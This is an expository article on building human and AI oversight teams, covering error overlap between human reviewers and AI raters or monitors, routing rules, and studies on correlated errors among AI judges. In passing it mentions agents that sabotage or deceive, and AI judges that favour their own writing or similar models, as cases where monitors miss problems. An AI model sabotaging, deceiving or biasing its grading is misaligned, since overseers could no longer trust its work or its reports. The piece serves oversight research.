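# Designing human and AI oversight teams around complementary strengths

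## Human and AI reviewers, and what it means for them to complement each other

Overseeing an AI system means judging its outputs or actions in order to train, evaluate or stop it. People used to do nearly all of this judging. AI systems now do most of it, and on many checking tasks they are more accurate than the people working with them. In a human and AI oversight team, both contribute to the verdict, and anyone designing such a team has to decide what the person's role is.

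### What reviewers check, and why AI took over most of it

During training, reviewers rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well, so the model also learns from the raters' mistakes. Before release, reviewers judge how the model behaved in tests. Once the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a code editor, reviewers watch what it does and can block an action. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that a failure at any of these stages carries over into the others. An AI system that judges another system's outputs is an AI rater (many papers say "judge"), and one that watches another system's actions while it works is an AI monitor.

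A single case may be small or very large. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,957 cases from eight datasets. In some, the reviewer only has to decide whether a factual answer is right. In others, the reviewer has to decide whether a model lied in a conversation, whether an agent's plan is dangerous, or whether an agent quietly sabotaged a long routine job it was doing.

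Cost and speed were major reasons for adopting AI raters. As Kim (2026) explains in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, expert human ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a language model rates quickly and cheaply. Early evidence also suggested that AI ratings resembled human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also lists the judges' known faults, including a preference for their own writing.

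To show that an AI rater is better than people, rather than just in agreement with them, researchers need correct answers to score both against. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for single human raters, who were recruited online and free to do their own research, and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. Xu and colleagues found a wider gap across eight varied sets of questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. People did better on only one set, which tested the detection of deception, and their lead was a single question out of sixty. GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, so the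 gap on such questions is probably wider today.

These people were not specialists, however, and the size of the AI's lead depends on how it is measured. Evaluations often pool several people's labels into one and count how often the AI matches it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that this makes the AI look better than it is wherever the people disagreed. With a matched baseline for the human raters, people led on all three benchmarks. In a long-running audit of business agents, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) found that whether the human reviewers or the AI judge did better depended on which quality they were judging, and that this changed over time. In scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers raised significant problems at a higher rate than a paper's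 best human reviewer but were less often correct. Whether people or AI are stronger therefore needs to be measured for each task, with the people who will do the reviewing.

### Four outcomes for one human and one AI

Suppose one human and one AI judge the same 100 cases without seeing each other's verdicts. Each case then falls into one of four boxes. The numbers below come from Shi and colleagues, rounded to whole cases. In their study, the human verdict was the vote of three online raters, and the AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

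| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 50 | 13 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 | 22 |

The human is right in 63 cases and the AI in 65. The AI is therefore the better single source, meaning the reviewer that is more accurate alone, and a team has to get more than 65 cases right to improve on it. The opportunity lies in the 13 cases where only the human is right, because following the human there would correct the AI's mistake. In the 15 cases where only the AI is right, following the human would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, which is the override risk. Both are wrong in 22 cases, so choosing between them can't help. Some of those may be shared misses, bad outputs or actions that both reviewers accept, which are especially worrying because neither reviewer flags them.

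A perfect router, which nobody has, would pick the right verdict whenever either the human or the AI had it. It would get 78 cases right, 13 more than the AI alone. Letting the human overrule the AI every time would gain the 13 cases that only the human gets right but lose the 15 that only the AI gets right, leaving two fewer correct than the AI alone. So the human's value depends on whether anyone can tell these two groups of cases apart before knowing the answers.

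The sizes of these boxes depend on more than overall accuracy. Another human could score 63, like the one in the table, but be right only in cases among the 65 that the AI gets right. The opportunity would then be zero, because this reviewer would be wrong in every case that the AI gets wrong.

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models still err often, so 13 in 100 isn't a reliable estimate for everyday oversight. They included only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they left out a test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. On a task like that, the opportunity could not exceed about 4 cases in 100, however good the human.

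The table also depends on every case having a right answer. Jain and colleagues argue that when the question is what people want, humans are by definition more accurate than any AI. That seems right about people in general, but it does not make one hurried rater a good guide to what people want.

### Beating the human, and beating both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two results that are easy to confuse. Human augmentation means that the human does better with the AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Only synergy is complementarity, and only synergy makes accuracy a reason to add a human to an AI that could do the checking alone.

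Suppose that, in the example, showing the AI's verdicts to the human raises the human's score from 63 to 64. A study that compared people with and without help would report an improvement, even though the AI alone would have scored 65 for less money.

Many studies compare human-AI teams only with unaided people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of research on human-AI collaboration, covers 1,955 measured effects, of which only 171 include a measurement of the AI working alone. On average, the teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than unaided people but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with mostly non-generative AI. Results varied widely around both averages, so some teams may well have outperformed both the person and the AI alone.

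Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in previous studies, AI explanations had improved teams only where the AI alone was better than the best team. They therefore chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate, and recruited more than 1,500 participants. All of their teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone, although explanations gave no significant gain over displaying the AI's confidence. Complementarity is therefore possible, and probably easier to reach when neither side is far ahead, though in AI oversight one side often is.

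### Routing and assistance

A team can use the differing strengths of humans and AI in two main ways. Routing, which some papers call hybridisation, means choosing case by case whether to use the human's or the AI's answer, for example by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and asking a person otherwise. Assistance means showing the human something the AI produced, such as a critique, search results or a suggested verdict, before the human decides.

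Routing leaves each case in its box, but assistance changes the human's answers and so moves cases between the four boxes, sometimes for the worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In that case, there is no opportunity for the two to complement each other. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a human and an AI who exchange information may also arrive at an answer that neither started with. Assistance could therefore correct a case that both initially got wrong, which routing cannot do.

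### The Fitts list and its critics

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by what each does best is much older than language models. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on the future of air traffic control in the United States, listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better than people. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long afterwards, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and powerful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better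 at".

The same report contains a less famous argument that bears more directly on oversight. People who watch an automatic system for long stretches get bored and inattentive, and when it fails they may not know enough about the situation to take over. Fitts and colleagues concluded that machines should generally monitor people rather than the reverse, and recommended research to test the premise.

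In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that lists of what people and computers each do best wrongly assume that their strengths and weaknesses are fixed. Handing a task to a machine changes the person's remaining work, and with it what the person is good and bad at. For instance, an air traffic controller who comes to rely on automatic advice may lose some skill at resolving conflicts between aircraft without it. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can coordinate instead of who does what.

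De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They accept that some of its eleven statements may no longer hold, but value it as a simple approximation. They object that theories of coordination give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function, and they point out that the 1951 report foresaw the loss of skill. Fitts himself was more critical of the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

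Shi and colleagues in effect tested a Fitts list for AI oversight. They turned patterns that Xu and colleagues had observed into written rules for dividing questions between people and the AI. People would get questions about named people and places that anyone can look up on the web, and conversations that might contain social manipulation. The AI would get most other questions, including those with long technical transcripts. A language model then applied the rules to each question. Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy did not differ significantly from using the AI alone or people alone, and was about 15 points below that of a perfect router. The patterns from one collection of tasks seem not to have carried over to another, roughly as Dekker and Woods would have predicted. The trial tested only one set of rules, but it suggests that a list of strengths gives at most a first guess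 about where a human will help.

Any oversight team still has to ask when differing errors make a human useful, and when a human is useful despite being weaker overall. The 13 cases in the example help only if someone can pick out enough of them without also picking up as many of the 15. The human in that example trailed the AI by two cases in 100. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, people trailed by 19, and it is much less obvious that they have anything to add.

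## When a weaker reviewer improves the result

Adding a less accurate reviewer can improve on a more accurate reviewer's results if the two tend to err on different cases and the team can use the difference. How much their errors have to differ depends on the accuracy gap and on what the reviewers report. With numerical scores, the team can give the weaker reviewer a small weight in every case, but it has much less scope to do this with only yes-or-no answers.

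### Averaging two scores

Suppose an AI rater and a human each score the quality of an answer from 0 to 100. Neither is biased, so their scores are right on average, but any single score may miss the true value. Let s1 be the typical size of the AI's error (its standard deviation) and s2 the human's, where s2 is larger than s1. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

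The team gives the human's score a weight w and the AI's score the remaining 1 − w. The combined score then has an average squared error, or variance, of

(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

The first two terms are each reviewer's own error, shrunk by the weight. The last term is the error that the two have in common, which averaging can't remove. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

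w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two scores, so it is positive unless the two errors are always identical. The weight therefore has the same sign as the numerator, which is positive only if r is below s1/s2. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) used two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that combining them could give a lower average squared error than either set alone.

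A human whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's (s1 = 1, s2 = 2), and whose variance is therefore four times as large, can still improve the result. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the human is 0.2, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8. But a plain average of the two scores would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the AI alone.

At r = 0.5 the best weight is zero, so the human adds nothing. To see why the threshold falls there, suppose a human makes exactly the AI's errors and then adds random slips. This person has no information that the AI lacks, and the correlation between their errors is exactly s1/s2. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, use the same case to show when a forecaster should ignore the weaker forecast. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove insight, because careless slips lower r too. They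 also lower s1/s2, so a careless reviewer gets no closer to improving the result.

At r = 0.8 the best weight on the human's score is −1/3, and the variance is 0.8 again. A negative weight moves the combined score away from the human's. If the AI gives an answer 60 and the human gives it 48, the combined score is 64. Because the errors are so closely correlated, both reviewers are probably wrong in the same direction, with the human further off, so the gap between their scores shows which way to correct the AI's.

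A very similar weaker reviewer is in theory as useful as an independent one, but this rarely works in practice because the team has to estimate r from past cases. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the team used the weight for 0.8, the variance would rise to 1.33, a third higher than the AI's alone. Radchenko and colleagues found that the best weights are especially unstable where they turn negative. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which often helps, although Radchenko and colleagues sometimes got better results with a different cut-off. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, observed more generally that weights which try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, and gave this instability as an important reason. A team with little data on its reviewers would probably do better to give the human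 a small fixed weight, or none, than to rely on a precisely calculated one.

### Yes or no verdicts

When reviewers give only verdicts, the team can't average them and has to pick one. The four outcomes in the earlier example show how much the team could gain by picking well. The AI's accuracy is the share of cases where both are right plus the override risk, and the human's accuracy is that same share plus the opportunity. A perfect router would be right in all three groups of cases, so it would beat the AI by the opportunity and the human by the override risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts, which Shi and colleagues write as min(opportunity, override risk). In the example, the amounts were 13 and 15 cases in 100, so the gain would be 13.

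The ceiling can stay high even when the human is much less accurate than the AI. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, people's accuracy was 19 points lower than the AI's. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, people would have been right on about half of the AI's mistakes, or 15.5 cases in 100. But they would also have been wrong on 34.5 cases in 100 that the AI got right, so siding with them in a randomly chosen disagreement would have been wrong more than twice as often as right.

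When reviewers give verdicts instead of scores, a rule that treats all disagreements alike can do no better than always following the AI, even if the human's and the AI's errors are completely unrelated. To be more accurate than the AI alone, the team needs a way to tell disagreements apart, such as a confidence rating, the type of case, or which reviewer flagged a problem.

### Misses that neither reviewer catches

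Oversight teams often care more about missed bad outputs and harmful actions than about overall accuracy. When the AI misses one, the chance that the human stops it depends on how often both miss the same ones.

Let p1 be the share of bad outputs that the AI accepts and p2 the share that the human accepts. If the misses are unrelated, both will accept a share of p1·p2. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, add the effect of correlation:

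shared misses = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

Each square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no error, so the second term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. If an AI misses 5% of bad outputs and a human misses 30%, the formula becomes 1.5% plus roughly 10% times r. The table applies this formula to 1,000 bad outputs, of which the AI misses 50.

| Error correlation | Both miss | AI misses that the human exposes |
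|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 35 (70%) |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 (50%) |
| 0.2 | 35 | 15 (30%) |
| 0.3 | 45 | 5 (10%) |

Here, a correlation of 0.3 removes nearly all of the human's value. The AI makes only 50 misses, so the two reviewers can share at most 50, and they reach that limit at a correlation of 0.35. The highest possible correlation depends on the miss rates, so the same correlation can leave much more room for improvement in one pair than in another. In the four-box example, where both reviewers were wrong in over a third of cases, the correlation was about 0.4 and a large opportunity remained. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

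By the same formula, a worse reviewer can be the better choice. Someone who misses 60% of bad outputs, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, would catch 40% of the bad outputs the AI misses. The more careful person in the table misses only 30% overall, but catches less than 40% of the AI's misses once the correlation between their misses and the AI's reaches 0.2.

Choosing a partner only for its independence may do little to reduce shared misses. Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs drawn from 15 AI models that judged the same factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairs from different developers' families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Their rate of shared misses was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. Lower correlation removes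 only part of the overlap, and a partner's higher miss rate can offset that reduction.

Shared misses are also hard to measure, because neither reviewer objects and the team's records show agreement. Measuring them requires a set of outputs already known to be bad. A hundred would be far too few in this example, because the AI would miss only about five. With a thousand, the AI would miss about 50, and a human who catches 35 of those would be easy to tell from one who catches 5.

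Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If both models accept both statements, each must have made an error. In their worked example, two models accept the same false statement in 10 out of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true statement, so the method detects the shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true statement, and the method misses the shared error. The method therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and it is least informative about models that seldom contradict themselves.

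### Who has to raise the alarm

Two reviewers who can each flag an action need a rule for when a flag counts. Under "either flags", a bad action gets through only if both reviewers miss it, whereas under "both must flag", it gets through if either one does. The "either flags" rule therefore catches more bad actions, but it also raises more false alarms. When bad actions are rare, it can raise a great many false alarms for each additional bad action it catches.

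Suppose agents take a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful. As before, the AI misses 5% of the harmful ones and the human misses 30%. Suppose also that the AI wrongly flags 2% of the harmless actions and the human 10%, and that all these errors are unrelated. The rates are invented, but other rates would produce much the same pattern.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
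|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Either flags | 985 | 117,882 | 0.8% |
| Both must flag | 665 | 1,998 | 25% |

Letting either reviewer raise the alarm catches 35 more harmful actions and adds almost 98,000 false alarms, or about 2,800 for each extra catch. If the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.3, the human would add only 5 catches, with more than 19,000 false alarms for each. Someone would also have to read all million actions. Whether the extra catches are worth it depends on how much damage one harmful action can do and how easily the system can respond to an alarm.

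*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), whose experiment is described below, mentions a railway control system in the Gothenburg area that ran two separately written programs. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Nobody had to decide which program was right, since stopping a train for a while was safe either way. The same approach might work for an agent whose actions can wait, but it might not for one in the middle of an urgent repair.

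"Both must flag" is roughly what happens when an AI monitor screens everything and a person confirms or dismisses its alarms. The person then reads 20,930 flagged actions instead of a million. In the example, this removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but loses 285 of the AI's 950 real catches. It can't recover any of the 50 that the AI missed, because the person never sees them. Correlated misses help somewhat here, because if the human's misses fall mostly on cases that the AI also misses, fewer of the AI's real catches are lost. A human who confirms alarms therefore needs different strengths from one who looks for what the AI missed.

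### Adding more reviewers

The classic argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches certainty (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

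The theorem compares a panel with its average member, and a panel of unequal members can easily be worse than its best one. If an AI that is right 95% of the time sits on a panel with two people who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 89% of the time, even if all three are independent, because the two people sometimes outvote the AI when it is right. The votes therefore need to be weighted by accuracy. On a question that is otherwise evenly balanced, the AI's verdict has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and each person's has odds of about 2.3 to 1. One person's dissent should therefore make the team less sure of the AI's verdict but not reverse it. The odds for independent verdicts multiply, so three people who disagree with the AI have combined odds of about 13 to 1 and should still lose, while four have about 30 to 1 and should win.

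Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose k reviewers are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of their average score is s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, whereas n independent reviewers would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers to which the panel is equivalent:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this loss and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The effective number of reviewers can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

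Kohli applied the formula to votes, where it is an approximation. Nine AI judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges of the same quality would hardly ever have been unanimously wrong.

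A tenth similar judge would add almost nothing to such a panel, but a different kind of reviewer might help. Four judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Adding a fifth of the same kind raises this to 1.9, while adding an equally accurate reviewer who has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the others raises it to nearly 2.4. This is the strongest case for adding a person to a panel of AI judges, but it depends heavily on the person being as accurate as the judges. If the person is much weaker, their score has to be given less weight, as in the case with two scores.

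### Why separate reviewers fail on the same cases

Reviewers who work separately can still make related errors. The best-known evidence comes from software engineering, where designers of critical systems hoped to make them more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and then taking a vote among the programs' outputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be admitted, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases,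 and in two of those cases eight programs failed. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 cases in which more than one program failed.

Shared teaching does not seem to explain the common faults, because they turned up in programs from both universities. Many were mistakes about geometry. For example, to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave very similar answers about which parts they found hardest.

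Around the same time, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically why this should be expected. Some cases are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 90% of bad outputs are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and two reviewers each miss 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Within each group, their misses are independent. Each reviewer misses 6.8% overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same output about 0.5% of the time. Instead, both miss 2.5% of the bad outputs, over five times as many, and nearly all of these are hard ones. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.33, although neither reviewer has influenced the other. In general, the chance of a shared miss exceeds the chance under independence by the variance, across cases, in the probability that a reviewer misses a case.

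Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions produced by different methods, for which different cases may be hard. Suppose, in the example, that the human and the AI each have a separate hard group of 10% of cases, which the other finds easy. Each still misses 6.8% of cases, but they both miss the same case only 0.23% of the time, half the rate expected if their errors were independent. So a human and an AI could in principle do better together than independence would predict. This depends on whether they find different cases difficult, and how separate the reviewers are is at best a weak guide to that.

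Small differences in working conditions probably don't keep reviewers from making the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause programs to fail together. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, reached a related conclusion about human experts. In their model, experts form an opinion by weighing pieces of evidence, and their agreement depends most on how far those pieces agree with each other. If all the evidence points the same way, even experts who weigh it very differently reach similar opinions. For oversight, this suggests that a human who reads the same transcript as the AI may be less independent than one with another source of information, such as knowledge of what the user wanted.

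The software result was controversial, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply to critics. They had limited their claims from the start. The experiment covered one problem, and it showed that voting between programs may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. They did not conclude that voting never works.

A recent repeat supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and admitted 48 of their programs, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Voting still helped a good deal. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. However, it is easier to improve on the average program than on the best one,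 since a program that never failed would gain nothing from voting with two others.

People who combine judgements may ignore any overlap in the information behind them. If a human and an AI are each 80% sure that an action is harmless, their combined confidence should be about 94% when their reasons are independent, but only 80% when they relied on the same clue. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper from the Kellogg School of Management, accounts for this overlap in a model of AI advice. In the model, the value of the advice is what it adds to what the person already knows, minus the harm from using it badly, such as by treating overlapping information as separate.

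### How large an accuracy gap the differences can make up for

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how much weaker one judge can be than another and still be worth including. The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as cats, ovens and bicycles, at four strengths each. People labeled each picture with one of 16 options and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each with four amounts of extra training on the distorted pictures, did the same task. The researchers then combined judges in pairs, using a statistical model that took in both their labels and their confidence.

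A human and a machine were less alike than two humans or two machines. In one of the main conditions, the correlation was about 0.4 for a human and a machine, about 0.7 for two humans, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. A human could therefore be a better partner for a machine than a second machine, even when each machine was more accurate than the human. Weaker machines also helped stronger humans, but these benefits held only within what Steyvers and colleagues describe as a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences. AlexNet, one of the weaker classifiers, sometimes helped a human less than a second human would have.

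They asked whether a mixed pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, while the test for oversight teams here is whether it beats the better single source. Their formula covers both comparisons. It uses the strength of each judge's signal, which is how clearly the judge's confidence in the right label stands out from its confidence in the wrong ones. As with numerical scores, the weaker judge should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the judges is below the ratio of the weaker signal's strength to the stronger's.

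The formula can be applied to a choice between two labels with a machine that is right 90% of the time. If the correlation between human and machine is 0.33, adding the human improves on the machine alone when the human is right more than about 66% of the time. The human has to be right about 82% of the time to be a better addition than a second, equally accurate machine whose correlation with the first is 0.71. If the human's correlation with the machine were zero, 70% would be enough to beat the second machine, but the image test didn't find that degree of independence.

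These correlations describe confidence across the possible labels, so they can't be used directly in the formula for shared misses. The result also depends on having that confidence data. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 67.4% of the time when the model used only the chosen labels. Adding the human's three-point confidence rating raised this to 70.1%, and adding the machine's more detailed confidence as well raised it to 74.8%.

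## How much human and AI errors overlap in practice

The usual alternative to pairing an AI reviewer with a person is pairing it with a second AI reviewer, which costs less and works faster. A person is worth the extra money only if they catch errors that the second model would miss. The natural benchmark for the overlap between human and AI errors is therefore the overlap between two models' errors.

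### AI systems checking AI systems

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

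Two models chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

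This measure differs from error correlation because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Some of those questions probably have one tempting wrong option that would attract people too. The measure does show why AI raters can score answers too highly, since a rater that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

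In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias using a different measure. Their similarity score is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises as the models' mistakes become more alike. AI judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). They also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies are from 2025, so they show the direction of the trend but don't measure the models that companies use as raters today.

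Choosing AI judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In the panel of nine judges that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes, the error correlation between two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

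Kohli also estimates that a panel of human annotators is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This is weaker evidence for using people than it appears, because the comparison with models favours them. The right answer to each item was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, and Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels per item from those same annotators. If 70 of the 100 made the same mistake, the answer key would record it as correct and count the other 30 as wrong. An error that most annotators make therefore can't appear in the human figure, whereas all nine models can be wrong together. People may well vary more than models do, but we can't tell by how much from this estimate.

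Pairing models from different families barely reduced shared misses in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues described earlier. Those tests used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal states. Most AI raters give written verdicts instead, so the researchers compared the two methods, with both set to accept the same share of claims. The two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers and 9.1% according to the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

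With the probes, a second model disagreed with about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted. The share of false claims that both models missed ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair. A team that wants a second AI rater would do better to test particular pairs on outputs known to be bad than to simply pick a model from a different company.

### Two studies of people beside AI

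Two related projects in 2026 measured how much human and AI errors overlap across a wide range of tasks. Xu and colleagues took 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science questions, long stories, puzzles and conversations in which an assistant might be deceiving someone. For each question, they used GPT-5-mini's most common answer from 20 attempts and the majority answer of three people. They recruited 420 people online from a pool of workers with experience evaluating AI. They excluded one source, a set of short factual questions, because the model got 98.3% of them right.

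Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to everyday oversight. The tasks in their eight datasets include judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, which of two replies a user preferred, and whether an agent's message is deceptive. They used the same kind of online workers, again with three people per question, and compared their votes with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the results for people working without AI help. For Xu and colleagues, the override risk, the share where both were wrong and the error correlation are calculated from the accuracies and opportunity they report.

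| | Xu and colleagues (GPT-5-mini) | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Override risk | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | about 22% | 22% |
| Perfect router | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Share of AI errors that people got right | 29% | 37% |
| Error correlation | about 0.3 | about 0.4 |

A perfect router would do almost equally well in both studies, but an ordinary team would find it much harder to benefit in the first. There, cases where only GPT-5-mini was right were about three times as common as cases where only the people were right. With Sonnet, the two kinds of cases were nearly equally common.

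The study by Shi and colleagues also allows a direct comparison between people and a second model. On the 3,163 held-out questions, Gemini and the human vote were almost equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, Gemini got 24% right and people got 37% right. The error correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, and on every dataset they got some questions right that both models missed. This is probably the best evidence so far that people can be better partners for an AI reviewer than another AI of similar accuracy.

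In both studies, however, the human answer is a vote of three people rather than one reviewer's judgment. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, individuals were right only 43.5% of the time, more than six points below the vote. Shi and colleagues found that panel size can easily distort such comparisons. On one dataset, leftover data from an earlier collection gave them about seven answers per question from people without AI help, but only three from people with it. The unaided people looked better simply because more of them voted, so Shi and colleagues removed the extra answers. A company planning to use one reviewer per case should therefore test individual reviewers rather than panels.

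### Which errors each side catches

Xu and colleagues read through the cases where only the people or only the AI was right and found patterns in three datasets. On factual questions, all 12 that only the people got right needed a single web search, while the AI did better on questions that linked several facts together. In conversations where an assistant might have a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical dangers. In long records of agents at work, people recognised behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage that could be found only by checking each step against the instructions.

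These patterns are plausible, but they are based on few cases. The other datasets each had only 5 to 14 cases where people were right and the AI was wrong. Written rules based on these patterns gave no significant overall gain when Shi and colleagues tried them on new datasets.

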